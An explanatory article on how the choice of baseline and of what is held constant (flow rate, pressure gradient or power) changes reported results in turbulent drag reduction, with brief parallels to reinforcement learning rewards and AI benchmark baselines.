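# How the choice of baseline can make an optimised objective look successful: drag reduction, reinforcement learning rewards and safety benchmarks

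## What a baseline is and how drag reduction is measured

A baseline is the condition against which someone measures an improvement. The same result can be a gain against one baseline and a loss against another. Suppose a household fits a new thermostat and burns 10,000 kilowatt-hours of gas over the following winter. It burned 11,000 the winter before, so against that baseline its gas use fell by about 9%. But the second winter was milder, and with the old thermostat the house would have needed only 9,500. Against that baseline, its gas use rose by about 5%.

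Researchers in several fields measure results against a baseline. Engineers who try to reduce fluid friction report its percentage fall relative to an untreated flow. Designers of learning programs sometimes reward a program for doing better than some reference, and AI safety testers compare a model with an older model, a rival method or a group of people. All of them have an objective, which is the quantity they want to make as large or as small as possible, and an optimiser, which searches for the settings that achieve this. The optimiser may be an engineer turning a dial, a computer working through a grid of settings, or a learning algorithm.

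Setting a baseline involves three choices. The first is what to hold constant. The household could hold the weather, the indoor temperature or the size of the bill fixed, and would get a different saving each time. The second is which costs to count. If the new thermostat also runs an electric fan, the gas meter does not register the fan's electricity. The third is the reference state, which might be the previous winter, an average of ten winters, or the house next door. Writers can easily name the reference state and leave out the other two choices.

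When a quantity should be small, its fractional improvement is (b − m)/b, where b is the baseline value and m is the measured value. The improvement is positive when m is below b and negative when m is above b. If every candidate is compared with the same b, changing b can change the size and sign of the scores but not their order, so an optimiser still selects the same candidate. The order can change if b differs between candidates, or if m starts to include a penalty that applies to only some of them.

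### Wall friction and the power to overcome it

Water moving slowly through a pipe flows in smooth parallel layers, which is called laminar flow. At higher speeds the layers break up into eddies of many sizes, and the flow becomes turbulent. The eddies carry fast fluid from the middle of the pipe towards the wall, where the fluid has to come to rest. The speed therefore changes more steeply close to the wall, and friction rises. This rise is large enough to reveal single patches of turbulence. Mukund and Hof (2017), in *The critical point of the transition to turbulence in pipe flow*, tracked such patches along a glass pipe 2 millimetres wide by detecting jumps in the pressure loss between two small holes in its wall.

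Which kind of flow occurs depends mainly on the Reynolds number,

Re = UD/ν

where U is the bulk velocity (the volume flowing per second divided by the cross-sectional area), D is the pipe's diameter and ν is the kinematic viscosity, the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. The ratio compares the fluid's inertia with its internal friction. In the 1880s Osborne Reynolds saw turbulence set in anywhere between about 2,000 and 13,000, depending on how carefully he had set up the pipe. Mukund and Hof place the lowest value at which pipe turbulence sustains itself between 2,020 and 2,060.

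Specialists in wall turbulence more often quote a friction Reynolds number, Re_τ, which is roughly the size of the largest eddies divided by the size of the smallest. *An energy-efficient pathway to turbulent drag reduction* (Marusic, Chandran and colleagues, 2021) gives typical values of 4,000 for a long-distance oil pipeline and 10,000 to 100,000 along the fuselage of a Boeing 787. Until then, the simulations with the most impressive drag reductions had all run at 1,000 or less.

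Friction acts on the wall as a shear stress τ, a force per unit area in the direction of the flow. Dividing it by the fluid's density ρ and the square of its speed gives a pure number, the friction coefficient:

Cf = 2τ/(ρU²)

To keep the fluid moving steadily, a pump has to supply as much force as the wall takes away. In a duct with cross-sectional area A and perimeter C, a pressure drop Π per unit length pushes each unit length of fluid forward with force ΠA, and the wall holds it back with force τC. Power is force times speed, so the pump delivers ΠAU, or τCU, for each unit length. Dividing by the wall area in that length, which is C, gives the pumping power per unit of wall area:

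P = τU

Frohnapfel, Hasegawa and Quadrio (2012), in *Money versus time*, base their comparison of drag-reducing methods on this balance. An aircraft's engines do the same job as the pump. Ricco, Skote and Leschziner (2021), in *A review of turbulent skin-friction drag reduction by near-wall transverse forcing*, attribute 50 to 60% of an airliner's drag in cruise to viscous friction, and estimate that cutting drag by 1% saves about 0.75% of the fuel on a long flight.

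Much of the evidence on drag reduction comes from direct numerical simulations. These solve the Navier–Stokes equations, the equations of motion for a viscous fluid, on a grid fine enough to capture even the smallest eddies, so they don't need a simplified model of the turbulence. They take a lot of computing time. Quadrio, Ricco and Viotti (2009), in *Streamwise-traveling waves of spanwise wall velocity for turbulent drag reduction*, ran about 250 such simulations of flow between two parallel walls, most with some 33 million degrees of freedom, and put the total at centuries of processor time. The simulated channel is short, and fluid that leaves at one end re-enters at the other. The fluid has to be driven to keep it moving, and the researcher must choose whether to hold the flow rate, the pressure gradient or the power constant.

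### How a moving wall changes the flow

Passive methods of reducing turbulent friction need no energy supply. The best known are riblets, fine grooves that run along the flow in imitation of shark skin. Ricco and colleagues put the largest reduction from riblets at about 8% in ideal laboratory conditions. Active methods use energy. Some rely on feedback, such as opposition control, in which sensors detect fluid moving towards or away from the wall, and the wall blows or sucks to counter it. Others are simpler and follow a fixed programme regardless of the flow. These include the two methods most relevant here, the oscillating wall and the streamwise-travelling wave.

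An oscillating wall slides from side to side in its own plane, at right angles to the stream, with velocity

w(t) = A sin(ωt)

where A now stands for the greatest sideways speed and ω sets the frequency. The wall never pushes into the fluid. Viscosity drags the fluid touching the wall sideways, that fluid drags the layer above it, and the motion dies away exponentially with height. The result is a thin sheet of fluid, the Stokes layer, which shears back and forth underneath the main stream. Its thickness grows with the square root of the period, so a slower oscillation reaches further up.

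Close to a wall, turbulent flow contains long streaks of slow fluid, lined up with the stream, and vortices that keep regenerating them. Ricco and colleagues explain that a sideways shear which keeps changing weakens this activity, and with it the mixing that brings fast fluid down to the wall. The change is essential: a steady sideways motion of the whole wall brings no lasting benefit. The Stokes layer must also stay thin, because a thick one feeds turbulence higher up and works against the calming effect below. (Physicists still debate the details of the mechanism.)

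The streamwise-travelling wave makes the sideways motion vary along the wall as well as in time:

w(x, t) = A sin(κx − ωt)

Here x is the distance downstream, and κ is 2π divided by the wavelength λ. At any instant, some strips of wall slide left while strips half a wavelength away slide right. This pattern travels along the stream, or against it, at speed c = ω/κ, although each piece of wall moves only sideways. Marusic and colleagues built an approximate version for a wind tunnel at the University of Melbourne, with 48 slats covering 2.4 metres of surface. Each slat slid 18 millimetres either side of its centre, up to 25 times a second, slightly out of step with its neighbours.

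With κ = 0 the whole wall moves together, and the wave reduces to the oscillating wall. With ω = 0 the pattern stands still, and each strip moves sideways at a constant velocity. This still acts as a kind of oscillation, because the streaks drift downstream over strips that move alternately left and right. Quadrio and colleagues capture both cases in the time a near-wall structure takes to cross one wavelength, λ/(V − c), where V is the structure's drift speed. If the wave speed c is close to V, that time becomes very long, and the wall beneath any one structure rarely changes direction.

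### Drag reduction, net energy saving and gain

Let a subscript 0 mark the uncontrolled flow, the flow with the device switched off. The drag reduction is

R = (Cf₀ − Cf)/Cf₀

If both flows carry the same volume per second, they have the same U. Because P = τU, pumping power then falls by the same fraction as friction, and R = 1 − P/P₀. This equality no longer holds when the flow rates differ, because Cf depends on the square of the speed as well as on the stress.

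R takes no account of the actuation cost, the power spent on running the device. To assess control methods for real energy savings, Kasagi, Hasegawa and Fukagata (2009), in *Toward cost-effective Control of Wall Turbulence for Skin Friction Drag Reduction*, used two further measures. With P_in for the actuation cost per unit of wall area, the net energy saving is

S = R − P_in/P₀

and the gain is the pumping power saved for each unit of power spent:

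G = (P₀ − P)/P_in

Some papers use DR for R, and NES or P_net for S. At a fixed flow rate, S = R(1 − 1/G), so for a device that reduces drag, S is positive exactly when G is greater than 1.

Three hypothetical devices show how much the measures can differ. Each acts on a flow that takes 100 watts to pump without the device, and the device does not change the flow rate.

| Device | Pumping power with device on | Actuation cost | R | S | G |
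| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 W | 20 W | 30% | 10% | 1.5 |
| B | 70 W | 40 W | 30% | −10% | 0.75 |
| C | 94 W | 1 W | 6% | 5% | 6 |

A and B have the same R, but B uses more energy than it saves once actuation is included. A has the largest net saving and C has by far the highest gain, so with the same measurements, maximising S would lead to A and maximising G to C. Real data show a similar conflict between R and S. Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that a control method's success depends on whether the goal is to reduce drag or energy use, and that some oscillating walls and travelling waves reduce drag but increase total energy use.

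P_in is usually calculated for an ideal device. Quadrio and colleagues count only the power needed to move the wall against viscous stress, and treat the resulting net saving as an upper bound on what real machinery could achieve. Motors, bearings and electronics would all consume additional power.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program finds the settings by trial and error. As Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and then receives a reward (a single number) together with the next state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The return is the total reward from a given moment on, and the agent learns a policy that makes the expected return as large as possible. Where a task has no natural end, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 keeps the total finite by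 shrinking later rewards, so that a reward k steps ahead counts only γ^(k−1) times its face value. The reward thus defines the objective, and the learning algorithm is the optimiser. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto warn that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished": a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. An engineer who rewards a controller for R when the aim is to save energy runs the same risk. (The field also uses "baseline" for a number that some algorithms subtract from the return to reduce noise in learning. This variance-reduction baseline is a different thing from a comparison condition.)

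### Why drag reduction is a useful case

The quantities in drag reduction are physical, so measurements from one instrument can be checked against those from another. Marusic and colleagues measured friction with a balance that registered the pull on the whole surface, and separately with a fine heated wire that recorded how quickly air speed increases with height. The power used for actuation and for pumping is measured in watts, so the two can be added. AI benchmarks rarely have a common unit for, say, the harm a safeguard prevents and the useful answers it blocks.

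For one slow, gentle wave, Marusic and colleagues reported that drag reduction rose from 1.6% at a friction Reynolds number of 951 to 13% at 12,800, an increase that would benefit aircraft. In 147 new simulations at friction Reynolds numbers up to 6,000, presented in *Turbulent drag reduction* (Gatti, 2025), drag reduction instead fell as the Reynolds number increased. Marusic's low-Reynolds-number figure came from simulations of a channel with a perfectly smooth wave, and the high one came from a wind tunnel with slats, so the two differed in more than Reynolds number. Gatti leaves the cause of the discrepancy open.

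Another dispute in the same talk was about what the comparison held constant. Simulations had suggested that wall motion works better in faster, compressible flow. In one set of cases, R rose from about 40% at 0.3 times the speed of sound to about 52% at 1.5 times, but the faster flow was also hotter. When the researchers cooled the simulated fluid to fix the ratio between its temperature and the wall's, R at the higher speed was about 43%, so most of the apparent benefit of speed disappeared.

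## Holding flow rate, pressure gradient or power constant

When a device lowers the friction in a duct, a pump can deliver the same flow with less power, or more flow with the same power. The outcome in a real system depends on the pump and its controls, but in a simulation the researcher decides it by choosing whether to hold flow rate, pressure gradient or power constant.

Under constant flow rate (CFR), the program adjusts the driving force at every time step so that the same volume passes each second. A successful device lowers the stress at the wall, so the fluid needs less driving force, and pumping power falls with it.

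Under constant pressure gradient (CPG), the driving force is fixed, and in steady flow the wall friction has to balance it. A device can therefore lower the average friction only temporarily. When friction drops, the unbalanced force speeds up the fluid until friction returns to its old value. The fluid then moves faster against the same resistance, which takes more pumping power. Researchers still call this drag reduction because the friction coefficient Cf falls when speed rises and wall friction stays the same.

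Under constant power input (CPI), the product of force and speed stays the same. When the device lowers friction, the fluid speeds up and the program reduces the force in proportion, so the flow settles at a higher speed and lower friction than before. *Numerical simulation of turbulent duct flows with constant power input* (Hasegawa, Quadrio and Frohnapfel, 2014) introduced this third option, which required five new lines in an existing simulation code.

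The choice hardly matters for a single flow. In *Does the choice of the forcing term affect flow statistics in DNS*, Quadrio, Frohnapfel and Hasegawa (2015) simulated one uncontrolled channel flow under all three conditions. The friction Reynolds numbers were within 0.25% of each other, and the profiles of mean speed and turbulence intensity did not visibly differ. Only the rarest and strongest bursts of wall friction differed, and CFR produced fewer of them.

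The choice matters when someone compares two flows. Hasegawa and colleagues give the example of a narrowed artery. The narrowing raises the pressure needed to drive the blood if the flow rate is held constant, but lowers the flow rate if the pressure is held constant. The pocket of recirculating blood behind the narrowing is also longer when the flow rate is held constant than when the pressure is.

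### Energy against travel time

Frohnapfel and colleagues show all three conditions on one graph. They consider someone who wants to push a given volume of fluid through a given duct and cares about the energy and time this takes.

The work needed to move one unit of volume along one unit of length equals the pressure gradient Π. By the force balance ΠA = τC, with A again the duct's cross-sectional area, the energy is

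e = Π = τC/A

In a given duct, then, energy per unit volume is proportional to wall friction. The time the fluid takes to cover one unit of length is

t = 1/U

The graph has energy e on the vertical axis and time t on the horizontal axis, so a flow closer to the origin on both axes uses less energy and takes less time. The slope of the line from the origin to a point is e/t, which is the pumping power, so all flows with the same pumping power lie on one straight line through the origin.

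Without a device, the possible flows form a curve. For turbulent flow in smooth ducts, an empirical formula due to Blasius makes Cf proportional to U^(−1/4). Since τ is proportional to Cf times U², this gives

τ ∝ U^(7/4), and so e ∝ t^(−7/4)

The curve slopes down to the right because slower transport uses less energy. Doubling the speed multiplies the energy per unit volume by about 3.4 and the pumping power by about 6.7.

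A successful device moves the flow from a point N on this curve to a point below and to the left of the curve. Under CFR the point moves straight down, because travel time stays the same and energy falls. Under CPG it moves straight to the left, because the pump draws more power for a shorter time, leaving the energy per unit volume unchanged. Under CPI it moves along the line from N towards the origin, with energy and time falling by the same percentage.

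The graph also applies to friction on a body moving through still fluid, such as an aircraft wing. The energy used per metre travelled then equals the drag force. Holding the cruising speed constant corresponds to CFR, and holding the thrust constant corresponds to CPG.

### A device that cuts friction by a quarter

Take a device that uses no power and cuts Cf by 25% at any given speed. Let u be the speed and s the wall stress, each divided by its value in the uncontrolled flow. With Blasius friction,

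s = 0.75 u^(7/4)

and the pumping power, relative to the uncontrolled flow, is su = 0.75 u^(11/4). Each condition then fixes one quantity at 1:

- CFR: u = 1, so s = 0.75.
- CPG: s = 1, so u = (1/0.75)^(4/7) ≈ 1.179.
- CPI: su = 1, so u = (1/0.75)^(4/11) ≈ 1.110 and s ≈ 0.901.

| Held constant | Flow rate | Friction and energy per unit volume | Pumping power | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flow rate (CFR) | unchanged | −25% | −25% | 25.0% |
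| Pressure gradient (CPG) | +17.9% | unchanged | +17.9% | 28.0% |
| Power (CPI) | +11.0% | −9.9% | unchanged | 26.9% |

The last column gives R = 1 − s/u², which compares Cf in the controlled flow with Cf at point N. R rises above 25% when the fluid speeds up, because Cf falls slightly with speed even without a device. Some of the extra flow under CPG comes from the extra pumping power, since an uncontrolled flow with 17.9% more power would also run about 6.2% faster.

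The net energy saving S can mislead badly outside CFR. This device uses no power for actuation, so S equals R. Under CPG both are 28%, even though the pump draws 17.9% more power. *Global energy fluxes in fully-developed turbulent channels with flow control* (Gatti, Cimarelli and colleagues, 2018) therefore restricts R, S and the gain G to comparisons at the same flow rate.

Friction is misleading in a different way at constant total power. Suppose a device uses 10% of the power and has no effect on the turbulence. The pump gets the remaining 90%, so the flow rate falls by 3.8% and the friction by 6.5%. Gatti and colleagues point out that a failed device can pass a test for "less drag" in this way, and they score devices by the ratio of controlled to uncontrolled flow rate instead. An optimiser set to minimise friction at constant total power could do well by wasting power.

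A simulation can be run under one condition and scored under another. *Relaminarization of turbulent pipe flow induced by streamwise traveling wave wall transpiration* (2025) simulates a pipe at constant pressure gradient (CPG). The drag reduction, R, can be calculated relative to an uncontrolled flow with either the same friction Reynolds number or the same bulk Reynolds number, which is based on flow rate. For the 25% device, a single CPG run would give R = 28% relative to one of these flows and 25% relative to the other.

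All of these numbers assume that the 25% does not vary with speed, but for real devices it usually does. Many of them raise the mean velocity away from the wall by a roughly fixed amount in units of the friction velocity √(τ/ρ). In a simple model by Gatti and colleagues, an increase of seven units raises the flow rate at constant power by about 22% at a friction Reynolds number of 200, but about 16% at 20,000. For this reason *Reynolds-dependence of turbulent skin-friction drag reduction induced by spanwise forcing* (2015), a study with 4,020 simulations, treats the velocity increase as more informative than a percentage.

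The ranking of devices also depends on this assumption. If every device uses no power and keeps its percentage cut in Cf at all speeds, the one with the largest cut wins under all three conditions. But the ranking changes if one device cuts Cf by 24% at every speed and a rival cuts it by 25% at the original speed but by only 20% once the flow is at least 10% faster. The rival wins under CFR, but under CPG it raises the flow rate by only 13.6%, against 17.0% for the steadier device. An optimiser that tests devices under only one condition would not detect this change in ranking.

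### Total dissipation

In steady flow, viscosity turns all the incoming power into heat. The total dissipation, the rate at which this happens, therefore equals the power input. For a device that needs no power, total dissipation has to fall under CFR, rise under CPG and stay the same under CPI, whatever the device does to the turbulence. Hasegawa and colleagues write that the sign of the change is "simply prescribed by the simulation strategy". (If the device draws power too, total dissipation under CFR can go either way.)

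In *Changes in turbulent dissipation in a channel flow with oscillating walls*, Ricco, Ottonelli and colleagues (2012) simulated the oscillating wall under CPG. In the case they examined most closely, R was 31%, but pumping power rose by about 22%, from 15.9 to 19.4 in wall units. Dissipation by the mean flow rose from 9.4 to 12.1, and dissipation by the turbulent eddies also rose. The rise in total dissipation is not specific to wall oscillation, since any device that reduces drag would cause one under CPG.

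The separate changes in mean and turbulent dissipation might still contain information about the device, and researchers disagreed about them for years. Gatti and colleagues list three studies of drag-reduced flows in which turbulent dissipation fell and two in which it rose, and they link much of the disagreement to the condition of comparison. To remove that influence, they tested two devices at constant total power. Opposition control, the feedback method with blowing and suction, raised the flow rate by 9.4%, and the turbulent share of dissipation fell from 41.0% to 35.6%. The oscillating wall raised the flow rate by 2.8%, and the turbulent share rose to 45.4%. (The wall's own Stokes layer turns about 9.5% of the total power into heat, which is more than the whole increase. Without it, the turbulent share falls here too.)

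So even at the same power, one successful device raised turbulent dissipation and the other lowered it. Gatti and colleagues conclude that neither mean nor turbulent dissipation can serve alone as the objective for optimising an active device. An engineer who trained a controller to reduce turbulent dissipation would have rejected this oscillating wall, although it increased the flow.

One piece of Ricco and colleagues' evidence depends much less on which quantity is held constant. They followed the flow from the moment the wall started to move. Turbulent dissipation rose first, then the turbulence weakened, and the flow sped up only after that. The flow rate hardly changes over this short initial period, and the turbulence responds in much the same way under CFR. Their explanation, that the moving wall weakens the turbulence by increasing its dissipation, rests partly on this sequence and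 not only on the final totals.

### Measured differences

In *The laminar generalized Stokes layer and turbulent drag reduction*, Quadrio and Ricco (2010) measured how much the condition matters for streamwise-travelling waves. They added simulations at constant pressure gradient to the 2009 simulations at constant flow rate, with the same nominal wave amplitude.

In both sets, the same regions of wavelength and frequency reduced drag, and the largest value of R was essentially the same. The sets differed most for waves that travel at about the speed of the near-wall eddies, where small changes in the settings change R sharply. CPG gave consistently larger reductions at high frequencies, and smaller ones for nearly stationary waves with long wavelengths.

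Quadrio and Ricco attribute most of the discrepancies to the wave settings. Near the wall, turbulence has its own length and time scales, which depend on the friction. At constant flow rate, a successful wave lowers the friction, so the eddies become larger and slower. A wave with the same frequency in hertz is then faster relative to the eddies, and its relative amplitude is larger. Two simulations with the same nominal wave therefore tested slightly different waves. The discrepancies support the view that the two conditions are equivalent when the scales are based on the friction in the controlled flow.

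For the 25% device, R was three points higher under CPG than under CFR. The same arithmetic predicts a gap of four or five points for the best waves, whose R is close to 50%, but the simulations showed almost no gap. The most likely reason is that a flow under CPG ends up at a higher Reynolds number than the same flow under CFR, and these waves become less effective as the Reynolds number rises. If so, the arithmetic is wrong to assume a constant percentage, and the waves' lower effectiveness under CPG offsets nearly all of the predicted gap.

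The apparent effect on the turbulence itself varies more than R does. Hasegawa and colleagues plot the fluctuations in streamwise speed above an oscillating wall, using data from CFR and CPG runs. Depending on the condition and on which friction velocity scales the data, the oscillation can appear to suppress the fluctuations strongly or to leave them almost unchanged, only slightly further from the wall.

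### The case for each condition

Most simulations of drag reduction use a constant flow rate (CFR). If the device reduces drag, friction and pumping power both fall, so the result is easy to interpret. The flow also settles sooner after the device starts. A recent example is *Gradient-free learning of a closed-loop wall controller for turbulent drag reduction* (2026), which uses a uniform force to keep the flow rate constant.

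The saving in computer time is smaller than it seems. Under CFR the researcher has to average the wall friction, which fluctuates more than the flow rate does, so the simulation has to run for longer once it has settled. Ricco and colleagues found that CFR and CPG needed about the same computer time at their Reynolds number. Frohnapfel and colleagues also note that under CFR the device changes the wall stress, which largely governs the turbulence near the wall, so the device's effect gets mixed up with that of a lower friction Reynolds number.

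CPG avoids this problem because the average wall stress is the same with the device on or off, so one set of wall units describes both flows. This makes CPG attractive for studying how a device works, which is why Ricco and colleagues chose it for the oscillating wall. Its drawback is that pumping power goes up, so someone running a pump would not see the result as a saving.

Each pump has a characteristic curve, which relates the pressure it delivers to the flow rate, and in general that curve matches none of the three conditions. But in most turbopumps (pumps with a spinning rotor), pressure falls as flow rises, while shaft power changes only mildly over a wide range. Hasegawa and colleagues argue that CPI may therefore be the most reasonable approximation. CPI also suits devices that consume power themselves, because the pump and the device share a fixed total power.

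The pump argument supports CPI for a pipeline with a turbopump and no other control, but many installations add a controller that keeps the flow rate or the pressure at a target value. For those, the controller's target is a better guide than the shape of the pump's curve.

### Leaving the choice to the application

In the slides *Comparing drag reduction techniques in the "money-vs-time" framework*, Quadrio, Frohnapfel and Hasegawa, who invented CPI, describe it as not "better" than the other conditions and say the choice depends on the application. They propose writing down a cost function, which combines energy and travel time into a single number for the designer to minimise.

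Frohnapfel and colleagues consider three cost functions. They add upper limits on energy and time, because otherwise the solution using the least energy could be to stop the flow, and the fastest could need infinite energy. If only energy counts, the cost falls most steeply straight down the graph, which is the CFR direction. If only time counts, it falls most steeply to the left, as under CPG, provided that the device's own consumption is negligible. For the sum of squares e² + t², which they describe as giving energy and time equal importance, the steepest descent is towards the origin, as under CPI. But CPI is only the best first step, because the path to the lowest achievable cost curves away from the line of constant power.

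The third case depends on the choice of units as well as the stated preference. Energy and time have different units, so adding their squares requires a conversion factor, and "equal importance" has no definite meaning until someone sets that factor. If someone measures time in half-minutes instead of minutes, every time value doubles, and the same formula gives time four times as much weight relative to energy. The flow that minimises the sum is then a faster one.

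Prices are a more natural way to set it. Suppose an operator pays a fixed price per unit of energy and a fixed price p per unit of travel time, so that the cost is

F = e + pt

On the uncontrolled curve, where e ∝ t^(−7/4), the cheapest speed is the one at which pt = (7/4)e, so energy makes up 4/11 of the bill, or about 36%. The 25% device multiplies e by 0.75 at every speed, which leaves this condition unchanged. The ratio e/t at the cheapest speed is therefore the same with or without the device, so the operator's best response is to keep the pumping power constant, whatever the price p.

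At that new speed the total bill falls by 9.9%. It would fall by 9.1% if the operator kept the old flow rate, and by 9.6% at the old pressure gradient. An operator who was already running at the cheapest speed therefore saves almost the same amount in all three cases, even though the headline figures are 25%, 17.9% and 11.0%.

Other users would see a much larger difference. A water company with a fixed volume to deliver has no use for extra flow, so CFR applies and the company saves a quarter of its pumping energy. CPG applies to a pipeline that already runs at the highest pressure its walls can bear and has customers waiting for more. It would sell 17.9% more and save no energy per unit volume. Both figures would be correct for the same device.

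A cost function therefore settles what to hold constant for only one user at a time. A research paper is seldom written for a single user, so its author still has to decide whose costs to adopt. A purely scientific purpose does not settle the choice either. The slides give the authors' own "application" as understanding physics, yet Quadrio and Hasegawa, with co-authors, used CPG for the oscillating wall in 2012 and CPI for energy dissipation in 2018. Near-wall turbulence is easier to compare at the same wall stress, and energy flows at the same power.

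Moving the dispute into the cost function makes it easier to examine, because the author has to state the relative value of energy and time, which a label such as CFR leaves unstated. A reader with other priorities can then replace that value. This requires the speed, the wall stress and the device's power consumption for each flow, since a single percentage is not enough to place the flow on the graph. It also requires data at more than one speed, unless the percentage stays the same as the speed changes. Frohnapfel and colleagues would also include the costs of making, installing and maintaining the device, spread over the volume of fluid it helps to move.

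## Counting the power spent on control

The 25% device in the last section used no power, but most active devices do. The net energy saving S and the gain G therefore depend on how researchers calculate the actuation power and which parts of it they count.

### The cost of moving a wall

An oscillating wall drags the Stokes layer, the thin sheet of fluid next to it, from side to side. The average power this takes, per unit of wall area, is

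P_in = ½ρA²√(πν/T)

where A is the wall's greatest sideways speed and T = 2π/ω is the period. Zhang, Hussain and Yao (2026), in *Direct numerical simulation of out-scale-actuated spanwise wall oscillation in turbulent boundary layers*, calculate the actuation cost in the same way. Doubling the sideways speed multiplies the cost by four, while halving the period multiplies it by only 1.4. The speed of the stream does not appear in the formula, so a wall with fixed settings uses the same number of watts under a slow stream as under a fast one.

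Wall units make this cost easy to compare with pumping power. They express speeds as multiples of the friction velocity √(τ/ρ) and times as multiples of νρ/τ. With a plus sign for quantities in these units,

P_in/P₀ = (A⁺)²√(π/T⁺)/(2U⁺)

In a channel at a friction Reynolds number of 200, U⁺ is about 15.9. Gatti and Quadrio simulated an oscillating wall with A⁺ = 12 at this Reynolds number in *Reynolds-dependence of turbulent skin-friction drag reduction induced by spanwise forcing*. R peaked at about 37%, for periods of 100 to 125. The formula gives an actuation power of 72 to 80% of the original pumping power, so S lies between −34% and −43%, which means that total power use rises by more than a third even though friction falls by a similar proportion.

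The data also include a wall that moves half as fast, with about the same period. Its drag reduction R is 25.5%, the formula puts the power spent on control at about 20%, and the net saving S is about +5%. Halving the speed therefore loses a third of the drag reduction but removes three quarters of the control power. As the wall moves faster, R levels off while the control power keeps growing with the square of the speed. An optimiser that controls the wall speed A and maximises R will keep raising A long after S has turned negative.

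### Reported savings for oscillating walls and travelling waves

Quadrio and colleagues give a maximum drag reduction of 45% for an oscillating wall, reached when the wall moves sideways about as fast as the fluid in the middle of the channel. They put the best net saving, after subtracting the power used to move the wall, at about 7%, which requires a much slower wall. This is slightly less than the 8% that riblets can reach without using any power.

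Travelling waves achieve much larger net savings, because the settings that reduce drag most are also among those that need the least power. At A⁺ = 12, Quadrio and colleagues found a maximum R of 48% and a maximum S of 18%. At the same amplitude, a stationary wave reduced drag almost as much, by 45%, but saved only 5% net, and the oscillating wall used more energy than it saved. Halving the amplitude raised the travelling wave's net saving above 26%.

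Gatti and Quadrio later searched systematically over amplitude as well as frequency and wavelength. Their best net saving at a friction Reynolds number of 200 was 31% ± 2 points, at an amplitude of about 6. R for this wave was 38%, ten points below the highest R in the earlier study, and the gain was 5.3. Even so, articles often introduce these methods by their largest R. *Coherent structure modulation and recovery in drag-reduced turbulent boundary layers* (2026) cites up to 40% for oscillating walls and 48% for travelling waves as evidence of their effectiveness.

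Because S is a difference between two larger numbers, it can change a lot when the comparison changes. In the compressible-flow simulations described earlier, fixing the temperature ratio removed most of the apparent effect of speed on R. Gatti also gives the net savings, which were about 10% in the slower flow and 31% in the faster one, or 18% in the faster one once the temperature ratio was fixed. Even then, the net saving was nearly twice as large in the faster flow.

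### Surface waves that mostly lose power

A wall can also ripple up and down. In *Drag Reduction and Energy Saving by Spanwise Traveling Transversal Surface Waves* (2019), Albers, Meysonnat and colleagues simulated ripples whose crests line up with the stream and travel sideways across it. They tried about 80 combinations of wavelength, period and height under a boundary layer, the layer of slowed fluid along a surface in an open stream.

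In the table, 48 of the waves lose power, 28 save some and three break even after rounding. The largest drag reduction, 26%, comes with a net power loss of 20%. The best net saving, 10%, comes from a slower wave that reduces drag by only 16%. Two waves each reduce drag by 13%, but one saves 4% of the power and the other loses 88%. The power needed grows roughly with the cube of the speed at which the surface moves up and down, so waves with short periods need much more power.

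| Control | Settings | R | Actuation cost | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oscillating wall | A⁺ = 12 | 37% | 72–80% | −34% to −43% |
| Oscillating wall | half that speed | 25.5% | 20% | 5% |
| Travelling wave, Re_τ = 200 | highest S | 38% | 7% | 31% |
| Travelling wave, Re_τ = 1,000 | highest S | 25.5% | 6.5% | 19% |
| Surface wave | highest R | 26% | 46% | −20% |
| Surface wave | highest S | 16% | 6% | 10% |

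Three of these controls have an R of about 26%, and their net savings are 5%, 19% and −20%. (The flows differ too, so the table is not a strict ranking of methods.)

### The 25% device with a running cost

Suppose the device from the last section, which cuts Cf by 25% at every speed, uses a fixed amount of power, equal to 10% of the original pumping power in one version and 30% in another.

At constant flow rate (CFR), pumping power falls to 75% of its old value. The version of the control that uses less power brings total power to 85% of that value, so S is +15%. The version that uses more brings it to 105%, so S is −5%.

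At constant pressure gradient (CPG), the flow speeds up by 17.9% and pumping power rises by the same percentage. The 30% device brings total power to 1.179 + 0.30 = 1.479 times the original. Energy per unit volume, which is total power divided by flow rate, is therefore 25.5% higher than in the original flow. But an uncontrolled flow at the new speed would need 33.3% more energy per unit volume than the original, so the device saves 5.9% compared with that flow.

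The table adds the case of constant total power, in which the pump gets whatever the device leaves.

| Held constant | Device's power | Flow rate | Energy per unit volume, against the original flow | Against an uncontrolled flow at the same speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flow rate (CFR) | 10% | unchanged | −15% | −15% |
| Flow rate (CFR) | 30% | unchanged | +5% | +5% |
| Pressure gradient (CPG) | 10% | +17.9% | +8.5% | −18.6% |
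| Pressure gradient (CPG) | 30% | +17.9% | +25.5% | −5.9% |
| Total power | 10% | +6.9% | −6.4% | −16.7% |
| Total power | 30% | −2.5% | +2.5% | +7.1% |

The net saving changes sign because the device uses a fixed amount of power, while the power it saves grows with flow speed. At the original speed, pumping takes 100 units of power without control, and the device saves 25 units but uses 30. At the higher speed, pumping would take 157 units without control, so a 25% cut saves 39, more than the 30 the device uses. The device breaks even when the flow is 6.9% faster than the original.

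A water company that has to deliver a fixed volume would lose money on the 30% device. A pipeline operator who already needs 17.9% more flow would use less energy with the device than by pumping harder, although each cubic metre would still cost more than before.

This result assumes Blasius friction, a 25% cut that does not change with speed, and a control power that is fixed in watts. The third assumption suits a wall that oscillates with constant amplitude and period, since the ideal power needed to move it does not depend on the stream. But the same motion is weaker relative to the near-wall turbulence when friction rises, so the 25% would probably change. If the operator retuned the wall to keep its settings fixed in wall units, the control power would grow almost in proportion to the uncontrolled pumping power. It would still be about 29% of that power at the higher speed, so S would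 be about −4% and its sign would not change.

### Sharing a fixed supply of power

When total power is held constant, researchers must decide how much of it to give the control device. Hasegawa and colleagues studied this choice for an oscillating wall at a friction Reynolds number of about 200. At each time step, their program subtracted the power the wall had just used from the total and gave the rest to the pump. They varied the wall's share and measured the flow rate.

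The flow was fastest when about 90% of the power went to the pump and 10% to the wall, carrying about 3% more fluid than when all the power went to the pump. When more than about 25% went to the wall, the flow was slower than with no control. Stronger oscillation would still have raised R at constant flow rate, or the flow rate at constant pressure gradient, so neither measure alone would have shown the loss.

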